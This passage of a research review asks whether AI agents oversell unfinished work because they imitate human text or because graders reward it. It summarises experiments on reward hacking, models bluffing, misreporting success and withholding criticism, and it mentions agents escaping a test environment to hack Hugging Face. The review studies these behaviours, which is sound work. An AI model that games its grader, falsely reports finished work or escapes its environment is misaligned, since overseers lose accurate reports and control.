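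In the discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model trained on it should have become careless, not malicious. Marks replied that the theory predicts more malice than before training, not a high level of it. In a made-up example, 1% of programmers are malicious, and 90% of them write insecure code, compared with 30% of the others. Seeing insecure code then raises the chance that its author is malicious from 1% to 2.9%, which is almost triple but still small. The reader also complained that the theory mostly explains results after they are known, and wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The same criticism applies to the imitation account of corner-cutting.

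The reader's point about base rates supports the imitation account, because careless workers are far more common than malicious ones. A training example that rewards a small shortcut should therefore mostly make the model act more like a careless worker. The model might then show other habits it learned from text by careless employees, such as making excuses, even if no grader ever rewarded them.

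But the theory doesn't imply that the Assistant will resemble an average employee. If a candid author were twice as likely as an overseller to write each post-training example, ten independent examples would cut the 30% share of oversellers to about 0.04%, and developers use far more than ten. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human characters in a model's internal representations, along a dimension that already existed in the base models. Taken literally, persona selection therefore predicts that competent post-training should nearly eliminate the overseller.

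One reply is that the examples may not differ between the two kinds of author. Careful workers who have finished a job and oversellers who have abandoned one both write confident, well-organised summaries. If the developers who pick the examples see only the summary, both kinds of author are about equally likely to produce each example, so the share of oversellers stays at 30% however many examples there are.

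Another reply is that good employees also cut corners under pressure. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* applies this to the kind of behaviour Greenblatt reported, describing overselling and cheating on hard-to-check tasks as what employees, students and consultants do when they have too much work and too little supervision. It argues that models inherit "all of us", not only the best of us, and cites Anthropic's finding that reducing calm-related activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced corner-cutting. Selecting a conscientious character would not prevent corner-cutting if the model has learned how conscientious people behave when desperate. However, the essay also mentions how the work is graded, and the remedies it proposes, such as better review and better incentives, would make just as much sense if the behaviour came from training rewards.

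A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning may not be limited to characters from human text. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* notes that the reasoning models write before they answer can become less readable under heavy reinforcement learning. If training only chose among human-like personas, that reasoning should have stayed human-like. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects training on long tasks to distort the existing persona instead of replacing it. The model might keep the concept of honesty but narrow it until convenient, misleading wording no longer counts as a lie. Calling an unfinished conversion an "additive approach" would be an example.

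Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. On one view they discuss, the model runs the Assistant as a character and has no goals of its own. On another, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character a given user found engaging, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. Similarly, a model trained by graders who read only the summary could switch to a persona that writes impressive summaries. Its behaviour at any moment would look like a person's, and a search of its training text would find people who wrote that way, but the model would have switched to that persona because graders had rewarded impressive summaries.

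### Describing a habit and exhibiting it

A model can learn that programmers skip tests without skipping tests itself. In the mixture, it can have an accurate p(x | z) for the careless author and still give that author almost no weight when it acts as the Assistant. The Cosmos Institute essay considers a version of this objection, that being able to play both a saint and a villain doesn't make an actor a saint. It answers that a model trained on the full range of human judgement has learned the distinctions that post-training needs. This explains how developers can select a good character, but it doesn't show that they have, and it gives no reason to expect a careless one.

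Text can also exhibit a habit or describe it. A status report that announces tests nobody ran exhibits overselling, which trains the model to make similar claims at that point in a report. If a textbook describes overselling and warns against it, the next-token loss trains the model to write such warnings in textbooks. Many documents do both. For example, a public review of an outage may quote the original all-clear email and then explain what was wrong with it, so the model learns both to write the email and what tends to follow it.

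Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can nevertheless change how it behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin. In another experiment, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it writes code in a certain way when it is being evaluated. It then began to write code that way when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

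In both cases, the text described the character that the model went on to play. A memoir about a lazy engineer describes someone else, so it would affect the Assistant only if the model treated the Assistant as that sort of engineer. Text about AI systems describes something closer to the Assistant, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text improved the resulting model's behaviour. Complaints that ChatGPT is lazy, or that Claude claims to have finished work it has not done, might therefore teach those habits more than complaints about colleagues do.

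AI systems now write some of the text that models are trained on. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, the research organisation Forethought argues that training a model on an earlier model's answers amounts to telling it to be the kind of entity that wrote them. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model took on its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. "AI agent reporting on a coding task" would therefore be one kind of author in the mixture, and a prompt that introduces the model as an AI agent would give that author more weight. Any overselling in the AI-written training data would then directly affect the Assistant, even if developers removed the status reports that people wrote.

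## Experiments that trace model behaviour back to training text

The most direct test of the imitation account would be to train two models on data that differ only in workplace text, give both the same post-training, and compare how honestly they report on their work. Wang and Levy did part of this by training small models on company filings, but they measured toxicity rather than honesty. Other researchers have varied the text about AI systems, or have kept the base models fixed and varied the later training. Their results still help show how strongly text can shape a model's conduct and how much of that effect remains after post-training.

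### Changing what models read about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic Research and its collaborators pretrained four models on data that differed in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Even at this size, a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a high-end AI chip, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

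One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, which language models had written for the experiment. One model's extra documents were stories, news articles and papers about AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's were about AI systems behaving well.

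The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning roughly that it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the official goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. They did not cover the other 1,503. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

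| What the model read about AI | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is not a strong leaning either way. Training on documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by six points, and only on the questions that the documents covered. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other questions. Text can therefore change a model's choices in situations the text does not cover, as the imitation account requires, but in this experiment only the good examples did this.

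All four models then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If the same were true of overselling, removing every inflated status report from the training data could make overselling harder to train away.

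Adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AIs late in pretraining worked almost as well as including such text throughout. The researchers added 500 million tokens of it, about a thousandth of all the pretraining text, at the very end of pretraining for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The company archives that AI developers have been buying are small by pretraining standards, but this result suggests they could still matter if developers used them in the last stage.

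These results provide only limited evidence about workplace habits. The models chose between two written options and never carried out a task. The extra documents closely matched many of the questions, and the researchers trained only one model per condition. They also did no reinforcement learning, which is the source of these habits according to the reward account.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour closer to corner-cutting. The researchers, most of them on Anthropic's alignment team, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that it never hacks and always tries to do what the user intended. The documents discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set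 or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to reward hack. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and an AI judge checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems.

In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. In a base version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The second-largest model did not cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and the researchers could not explain why. Some of the criteria for reward hacking were loose enough that a well-meaning model could meet them, for example by using pretentious language when the user had asked for sophisticated language.

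Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. The already rare attempts to tamper with the tests in a programming task fell to about zero. Slight increases in reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance. The researchers applied each kind of post-training separately, and they expect the full sequence that developers use to remove more of the effect.

They also ran a smaller experiment on post-trained models that showed very little reasoning about how to earn reward. When they trained these models in a toy setting that rewarded cheating, all of them cheated more, but those earlier trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. A tendency learned from text may therefore disappear in post-training and still affect what a model learns if later training rewards it. If so, the imitation and reward accounts would both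 be partly right, and a test just after post-training would not detect the text's effect.

Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They trained their models on 92 to 150 million tokens about a single theme, in three passes, which is far more concentrated exposure than a model would get from public text. The documents also discussed Claude by name, so the results may not extend to descriptions of careless engineers.

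### Keeping the base model and swapping the later training

Researchers can learn something about pretraining without paying to pretrain new models, by training existing base models further on different data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data (example requests with answers) that normally goes with each. They trained each base model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models. If a bias comes from pretraining, it should stay with the base model when the instruction data changes.

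The researchers scored each model on 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement. To test for it, they asked the model what level of resources to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after first asking whether the level should be above 74%. The score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and was positive when the model erred in the same direction as people.

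The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether the points clustered by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when models are no closer to their own group than to the other. The average score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

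The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, although the models did not group strongly by either. It is less clear that the pretraining text mattered, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. During fine-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have left more of the base model's tendencies in place than full training would. They also did no reinforcement learning.

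The scores are also hard to explain as simple imitation of people. For the three biases with scores from before and after the standard instruction training, the base models showed almost no bias, scoring between −0.03 and 0.09. After instruction training, the scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out. But on two of the three biases OLMo's score became negative, meaning it erred in the opposite direction from people. Pretraining may well have caused this, but it is hard to see how copying human errors could lead a model to make the opposite ones.

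### Reproducing programmers' bugs

Public code is workplace text, and its bugs are examples of bad work, whereas the documents that Hu and colleagues used only described bad behaviour. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested whether early code-writing models repeated programmers' mistakes. The researchers used a public collection of "simple, stupid bugs" in Java programs that programmers had later fixed by changing a single statement. For 16,899 of these bugs, they gave a model the code leading up to the bug and checked whether it continued with the original bug or the later fix.

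The largest version of OpenAI's Codex produced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, a ratio of almost two to one. It wrote something else in the other 10,180 cases, and when the researchers checked a sample of these by hand, about 90% were also wrong. Across nine models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. Larger models did somewhat better within each of the three families. In the CodeGen family, for example, the ratio fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as the models grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters, because fixes rose faster than bugs.

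The two-to-one ratio of bugs to correct lines covers only places where a programmer had made a bug of this kind, which happens about once in 1,600 lines. In many of those places the most natural continuation is probably wrong, which would explain the programmer's mistake. A model that predicts natural continuations would make the same mistake even if that bug never appeared in its training data.

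It is also unclear whether the models had memorised the bugs. Programmers had fixed all of them by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data for Codex in 2020 or later, so if the data included these projects, it probably contained the corrected files. Copies of the buggy code may have survived elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't check whether the data included them because OpenAI had not published it. Codex gave the bugs and the fixes similar probabilities, so neither seemed to be an unusual output for the model.

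The surrounding text made a large difference. When Jesse and colleagues had another model write a comment describing the code and put it before the line in question, the largest Codex model's ratio fell to 1.03. The comment was based on the corrected line, so it may have revealed part of the answer. But the ratio still fell, from 1.96 to about 1.6, when they based the comment on the buggy line. One explanation is that careful programmers comment their code more often, so comments led Codex to write more like them. That would fit the idea of text as a mixture of authors. However, the smaller CodeGen and PolyCoder models did worse with the misleading comments, so the explanation does not hold for every model.

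Codex is long out of date, and newer models also make other kinds of mistakes. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts the bugs of three models into ten types. In 20.77% of the faulty samples, the model had misinterpreted the request, which copying a programmer's faulty line would not explain.

Of these experiments, the one on simple bugs uses the text closest to everyday work, and it suggests that models can pick up errors from that text. But the programmers who wrote these bugs did not know they were there, which is different from an agent leaving out a difficult part of a job and reporting it as done. A model could learn to repeat people's accidental errors without learning to cut corners as they do.

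### Preferring fashionable advice

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), which Fortune covered, examines opinions that models may have absorbed from business writing. The researchers gave seven leading models seven choices between opposing business strategies, running each choice 50 times per model. Almost every model favoured distinctive products over low prices, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and the long term over the short term. The models differed clearly only on whether a company should explore new markets or exploit the business it already has.

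The researchers then ran over 15,000 trials in which they varied the prompt for ChatGPT, and another 15,000 in which they varied the company it was advising. On the choices about distinctive products and helping workers, changing the prompt always shifted the share of fashionable answers by less than 2%. On the other five choices, the answers shifted by 22% on average, mostly because the researchers had reversed the order of the options. Describing the company, even in detail, shifted the answers by only 11% on average, in either direction. When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended doing both, which strategy scholars have long warned against.

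Romasanta and colleagues attribute these preferences to the associations that business words carry in the training text. This is plausible, since the internet has far more text about startup culture than about efficient supply chains. But they tested only models that had already been through post-training. The preferences could also come from that stage, if the people who rate answers favour advice that sounds modern and humane. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would at least have to put the same questions to base models.

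Some quirks in model behaviour may not come from human text, and the effect of option order is a possible example. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models picked the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would have given about 37%. They attribute this to how developers train models, for example with human ratings, but describe human-written text as a likely source of biases such as anchoring. They tested neither attribution.

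Even if the training text is the cause, trendslop is weak evidence about skipped checks or false reports of success.

### Comparing finished models with people

If agents oversell because people do, their behaviour should stay recognisably human after post-training. Several studies have found that post-training makes models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. They gave models the transcript of each session and measured how much probability the models put on what the participant did next. This is the loss used in pretraining, applied to people's choices.

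Base models nearly always predicted people better than the assistants built from them. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. But the gap has been growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base models predicted people better. Greenblatt complained of overselling in some of the most heavily post-trained models available. If overselling were a leftover from human text, one would expect it to fade as post-training moved models further from human behaviour.

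Post-trained models are generally more predictable than people, but Binz and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the gap. If post-training had only made the models surer of the most common human answer, they would have picked that answer at least as often as before, but they picked it less often. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models learn human shortcuts in reasoning and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

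Their result seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that biases were much stronger after instruction training than before it, but both can be true. If people fall for a framing effect 60% of the time and a model falls for it every time, the model is more biased than people and also imitates them poorly. An agent could likewise make false claims of success more often than any human employee would, and counting those claims alone would not show whether it had learned to make them from people.

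Binz and colleagues also gave each model details about the participant, including age, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This is slight evidence against the idea that a model given a job will take on the habits of people who usually do it, although personal details are not the same as a job. Further training can also make models behave more like people. Centaur, a model trained on part of the same data, predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before that training, on experiments left out of the training data.

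Writing style shows a similar trend. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares what base and post-trained models write from the same opening, and concludes that post-training moves the text away from ordinary human writing. Developers choose post-training examples that are polished, well structured and liked by raters. The tidy closing messages with check marks that Greenblatt received may therefore come more from those examples than from real status reports, which are often short and badly formatted.

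Finished models can also be steadier and more cautious than people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the seller in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round, the seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item would not sell. People set an average reserve of 27.3 (standard deviation 23.2). The models' averages were between 16.1 and 23.4 (standard deviations between 7.6 and 11.7), and they earned about as much as people did. Giving the models records of human play brought their behaviour closer to people's, but it still varied less. The paper also cites Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who found that models' mistakes on reasoning problems often don't match human biases.

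These models are now old, and an auction is not much like a coding project. But people have linked some human mistakes in such auctions to overconfidence, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Whatever makes an agent overconfident about its work evidently does not make it act like an overconfident person in every setting.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examined which human behaviours post-training removes. The researchers compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In a bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split some money. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to "accept" and "reject", and calculated how well these probabilities matched what people did. In 235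 usable comparisons, the base model was the closer match 213 times and the post-trained model 22 times. Base models also led by about five to one when both received identical prompts.

The results reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won in the first round of the longer bargaining games, by 61 to 32, but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models expect the behaviour that people approve of. This expectation predicts people well when the players have no history, but over several rounds people bluff and retaliate. Since the post-trained models did better in the simpler settings, they had not become worse at predicting people in general.

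In one of the games, a seller who knew a product's quality sent a message to a buyer. The seller profited from every sale, even of a bad product, which gave it a reason to oversell. But language models played the sellers and people played only the buyers, so the data show how people respond to overselling but not how they oversell.

Shapira and colleagues explain their findings with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving too far from its base. The best a model can do under such training is to give each response x this probability:

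π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the response, r(x) is the response's score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose the base model retaliates 30% of the time and cooperates 70%, and raters score cooperation 2β higher than retaliation. The odds of cooperation then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and retaliation falls to about 5%.

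By the same formula, these results are weaker evidence against the imitation account than they first appear. If raters can't detect overselling and score inflated and honest reports equally, training leaves the share of inflated reports where it was in the base model, even while it removes other human behaviour that raters can see and dislike. If raters score inflated reports higher by β, a 30% share rises to 54%, so a modest preference for inflated reports would make overselling the model's usual behaviour.

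## Reinforcement learning and rewards for work that only looks finished

Training can make inflated reports more common even when the grader scores them no higher than accurate ones, because honest work usually takes more effort. Suppose an agent has to migrate a database, and the grader scores only its closing summary. To discourage rambling, the developers also subtract 0.1 from the score for every 100,000 tokens the agent uses. The whole job takes 450,000 tokens, and the job without its hardest part takes 150,000. The summary looks convincing either way and earns the full mark of 1. After the deduction, the finished job scores 0.55 and the unfinished one 0.85, so training makes the agent more likely to skip the hard part next time.

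Reinforcement learning can penalize honest work in other ways too. An agent that attempts the hard part of a task may cause a crash or fail a test, which a grader will mark down, while leaving that part out produces no visible error to penalize. A long attempt may also exceed the model's context window and score zero.

### Why Greenblatt and Byrnes blame the graders

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes the habits he saw mainly to poor incentives on hard-to-check tasks. He bases much of this on the fact that the agents tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong and that no program could easily check. He guesses that training rewarded leaving out anything that might fail visibly and not mentioning the omission. Opus 4.5 also often declared a job finished just before its working memory ran out. This could be because attempts in training failed whenever they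 hit the limit, or because longer attempts lost points.

Greenblatt explains the agents' poor testing in the same way. They were reluctant to run a finished program from end to end, even when he asked, and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. In training, failed tests probably coincided with low scores, so agents did better by avoiding tests that might fail. In the asynchronous conversion, the existing tests used the old functions. Greenblatt thinks the agent may have left those functions in place because training had punished it both for changing tests and for making them fail. If so, the penalty for changing tests, which was meant to prevent cheating, encouraged a different kind of cheating.

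Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less than Claude did but was worse at loosely specified tasks. He suggests that Anthropic may have trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such tasks but also teach them to impress graders. Greenblatt is inferring the training from the behaviour, though, and says he is making many guesses. He is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers corrected all the scoring in their current training tasks.

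Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each kind of training scores. He expects each to produce its own kind of misbehaviour:

| What training scores | Misbehaviour to expect | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to its training text (pretraining, and later training on example answers) | Any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 |
| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o |
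| Passing an automatic test | Satisfying the test by any available means | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Approval from another language model | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | The habits Greenblatt described |

The Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, picked fights with users and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes says Sydney was trained only by imitation, so he traces its jealousy and spite to human text. One reader objected that this doesn't explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other models of the time. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

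Byrnes puts Greenblatt's agents in the last row because they behave like models that have spent a long time persuading another model that they succeeded. A language model acting as judge can follow the ordinary meaning of an instruction, so an agent gains little by taking it absurdly literally. On a complicated task, however, the judge loses track of what happened, and the agent learns that misleading the judge earns reward.

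The table is weaker evidence about corner-cutting than it looks. Byrnes calls the vices in the first row the "seven deadly sins", which include sloth and pride, so an agent that stops early and boasts about the result would also fit in that row. His better argument is that the trickery appears mainly on tasks that confuse a judge, but a model that had learned to bluff from employees would show the same pattern, because they also bluff most where the boss can't check. Byrnes also says he doesn't use language models heavily and relies on other people's reports.

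The economist Daron Acemoglu blames the same stage of training for cheating, sycophancy and overconfidence in wrong answers. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that these faults arise because developers optimise for approval, engagement, completion rates and benchmark scores. He also suspects that each new skill may distort a model's behaviour elsewhere, because developers adjust the whole model each time they train it for a specific task, but he says the models are too opaque for anyone to be certain.

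An agent can learn to do all of this without thinking about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks most of the behaviour he saw comes from a mix of habits that did well in training, rather than from a single aim.

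### How text and reward combine

The formula that Shapira and colleagues used, which reweights each response by exp(reward/β), shows how much a grader's preference can change a habit the model already has. Suppose that every oversold report scores g more than every honest one. If p is the share of reports that the starting model oversells and p′ is the share after training, then:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × exp(g/β)

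In the database example, g is 0.3. With a β of 0.1, g/β is 3, and training multiplies the odds of overselling by e³, or about 20. A model that began by overselling 10% of its reports would end by overselling 69% of them, and one that began at 1% would end at 17%. Other values give these results:

| Share oversold before training | g/β = 0 | g/β = 1 | g/β = 3 | g/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% |
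| 10% | 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 30% | 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |

The effects of the text and the reward multiply, so the imitation and reward accounts are partly complementary. If workplace text had given the model its initial 10%, both the text and the grader would be necessary for the final 69%. A developer could bring the share of oversold reports back to 10% by correcting the grader so that honest and oversold reports scored the same. Getting the same result by changing only the text would require cutting the starting share from 10% to about 0.55%.

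A grader that can check the work makes g negative. If overselling lowers reward/β by 3 on tasks with good automatic tests, a starting share of 10% falls to 0.55% on those tasks. The same model could therefore be almost perfectly candid about work that is easy to check and oversell most work that is hard to check, if it learned to tell the two kinds of task apart.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size, because developers seldom publish β or g for their models. The formula also describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. The smaller β is, the less the starting share matters. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring habit takes over completely if its starting share is above zero, and the text contributes only by making the habit possible.

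### Experiments in which models learned to bluff

Bluffing can take over even in a model that starts out almost entirely honest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with rewards that required verification for one kind of answer but not the other. In one task, the model judged whether a Python function was correct. It could call the function buggy and supply an input that made it fail, which a program could verify, or it could call the function correct, which tests can never fully prove. A verified bug earned a reward of r, and "correct" earned b without any check. The model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct, and it always received b for doing so.

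The researchers used a common training method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, and that an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, so that it earns pr on average. The two kinds of answer then differ from the group's average by these expected amounts:

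bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

In every group of responses that contains both honest attempts and bluffs, training favors whichever earns more reward on average. Honest attempts should therefore persist when pr/b is greater than 1, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, r is the reward for success, and b is the reward for a bluff. If a verified bug earns a reward of 1 and a bluff earns 0.5, a model that finds the bug 80% of the time does better by trying, while one that finds it 10% of the time does better by bluffing.

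The reward account can explain where the habits appear. Developers prefer to train on tasks that a model usually fails, because a group of attempts that all succeed has no above-average answers to reinforce. Honest attempts earn the least reward on these tasks, so a bluff that earns any reward at all can beat them. One would therefore expect the worst habits near the limit of a model's ability, which is where Greenblatt found them.

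Most of the runs used logic puzzles, in which the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Before training, one model gave the honest answer on 99% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. After Bottman and Oblomkov trained it with pr/b set to 0.80, it did so on at most 3%. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with a similar drop in honest answers. Training with a grader that rewards unchecked claims can thus turn a very rare false claim into the usual answer, without any new human text.

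In a second set of runs, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, at the rate at which the starting model succeeded. This reward had the same average value at the start but did not increase if the model improved. Below the threshold, they ran nine pairs that differed only in whether the reward for an honest attempt was random or depended on a check. All nine randomly rewarded models collapsed. Of the nine checked models, five ended mostly honest, four of them after first falling to between 6% and 48% honest answers, and two ended in between. The checked models became better at the task, and in some runs this raised the average reward for an honest attempt before bluffing had displaced honest attempts. A reliable checker therefore catches false claims and also increases the reward for honest work as the model improves.

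Learning to answer "correct" for correct programs also made the models more likely to give that answer for buggy ones. In one run with correct programs in the training set, a code model identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 92% in a run without them. Agents might learn to oversell their work in a similar way. Training on tasks they finish, where "the job is done" is the right report, could make them more likely to report the same about unfinished tasks.

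Much larger rewards for honesty caused the opposite mistake. When pr/b was 3, two code models labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy. If developers reward agents too much for admitting problems, the agents might likewise report problems that don't exist.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the bluffing models could still distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity to separate puzzles with valid conclusions from those with invalid ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of the model. Given a random puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked the valid one higher 92% to 99% of the time. Training had changed what the models reported more than what they could distinguish, which would explain how Greenblatt's agents could announce success and then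 readily describe the failure when he asked. However, the models had only a few billion parameters and gave one-word verdicts, and the researchers had deliberately built the flaw into the reward.

An experiment with a word game comes closer to overselling in ordinary prose. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) asked the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to connect two words by a chain in which each neighbouring pair occurs in a common phrase, such as "step" and "game" in "step up your game". The model then had to list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. Another language model read the whole answer, including these criticisms, and decided which links were valid, so a frank list of flaws could lower the score.

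In one pair of example answers, the model has to get from "deep" to "nowhere". In the honest answer, it goes through "down" and acknowledges that "down nowhere" is not a standard phrase. In the other, it goes through "in", cites "nowhere in the world" to justify "nowhere in", and concludes that both links meet the requirements.

Biddulph and Carroll optimised the model for this score with reinforcement learning and, separately, by leaving the model unchanged while other language models rewrote its instructions to raise the score. Both methods produced versions that often withheld honest criticism. The rewritten instructions often explicitly described this way of raising the score, and deleting those lines reduced the behaviour. The flaw in the grading seems to have been enough to bring out the behaviour, whether the optimisation changed the model or only its instructions. The second method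 confirms this less strongly than it could, because the models that rewrote the instructions tended not to suggest cheating, and in most experiments the researchers had asked them to look for it.

The game also shows why an earlier source is difficult to rule out. In a previous version, with a milder request for self-criticism, Qwen hardly criticised itself whatever its instructions. It must have acquired that reluctance before the experiment, either from pretraining or from its developers' post-training. In this case, the developers of a training task can remedy the problem simply by removing the commentary before the grader sees the answer.

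IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four more flawed training setups. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right, but the researchers seldom audited these reports. The models learned to claim they were right whether or not they were. They first did this by chance, and training then amplified it, as the reweighting formula would predict for a rare habit that scores well. In another setup, the score for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. Cheating raised the score from the start, and the models came to write summaries that scored well but were less coherent and less useful. The researchers saw such behaviour in almost every case, and their tests included base models, so a model doesn't need to be trained as an assistant before it can learn to cheat.

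The reward account also requires habits to spread beyond the tasks that rewarded them, since no grader scores an agent's work for a customer. The IBM team found that models which had learned one exploit could generally use or discover others more easily. Training a second model on a cheating model's outputs also made the second model cheat more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely. These findings make it plausible that agents carry a habit of impressing graders into ordinary work. It is harder to establish whether this explains the particular habits that users report, because outsiders can't inspect the training tasks of commercial models.

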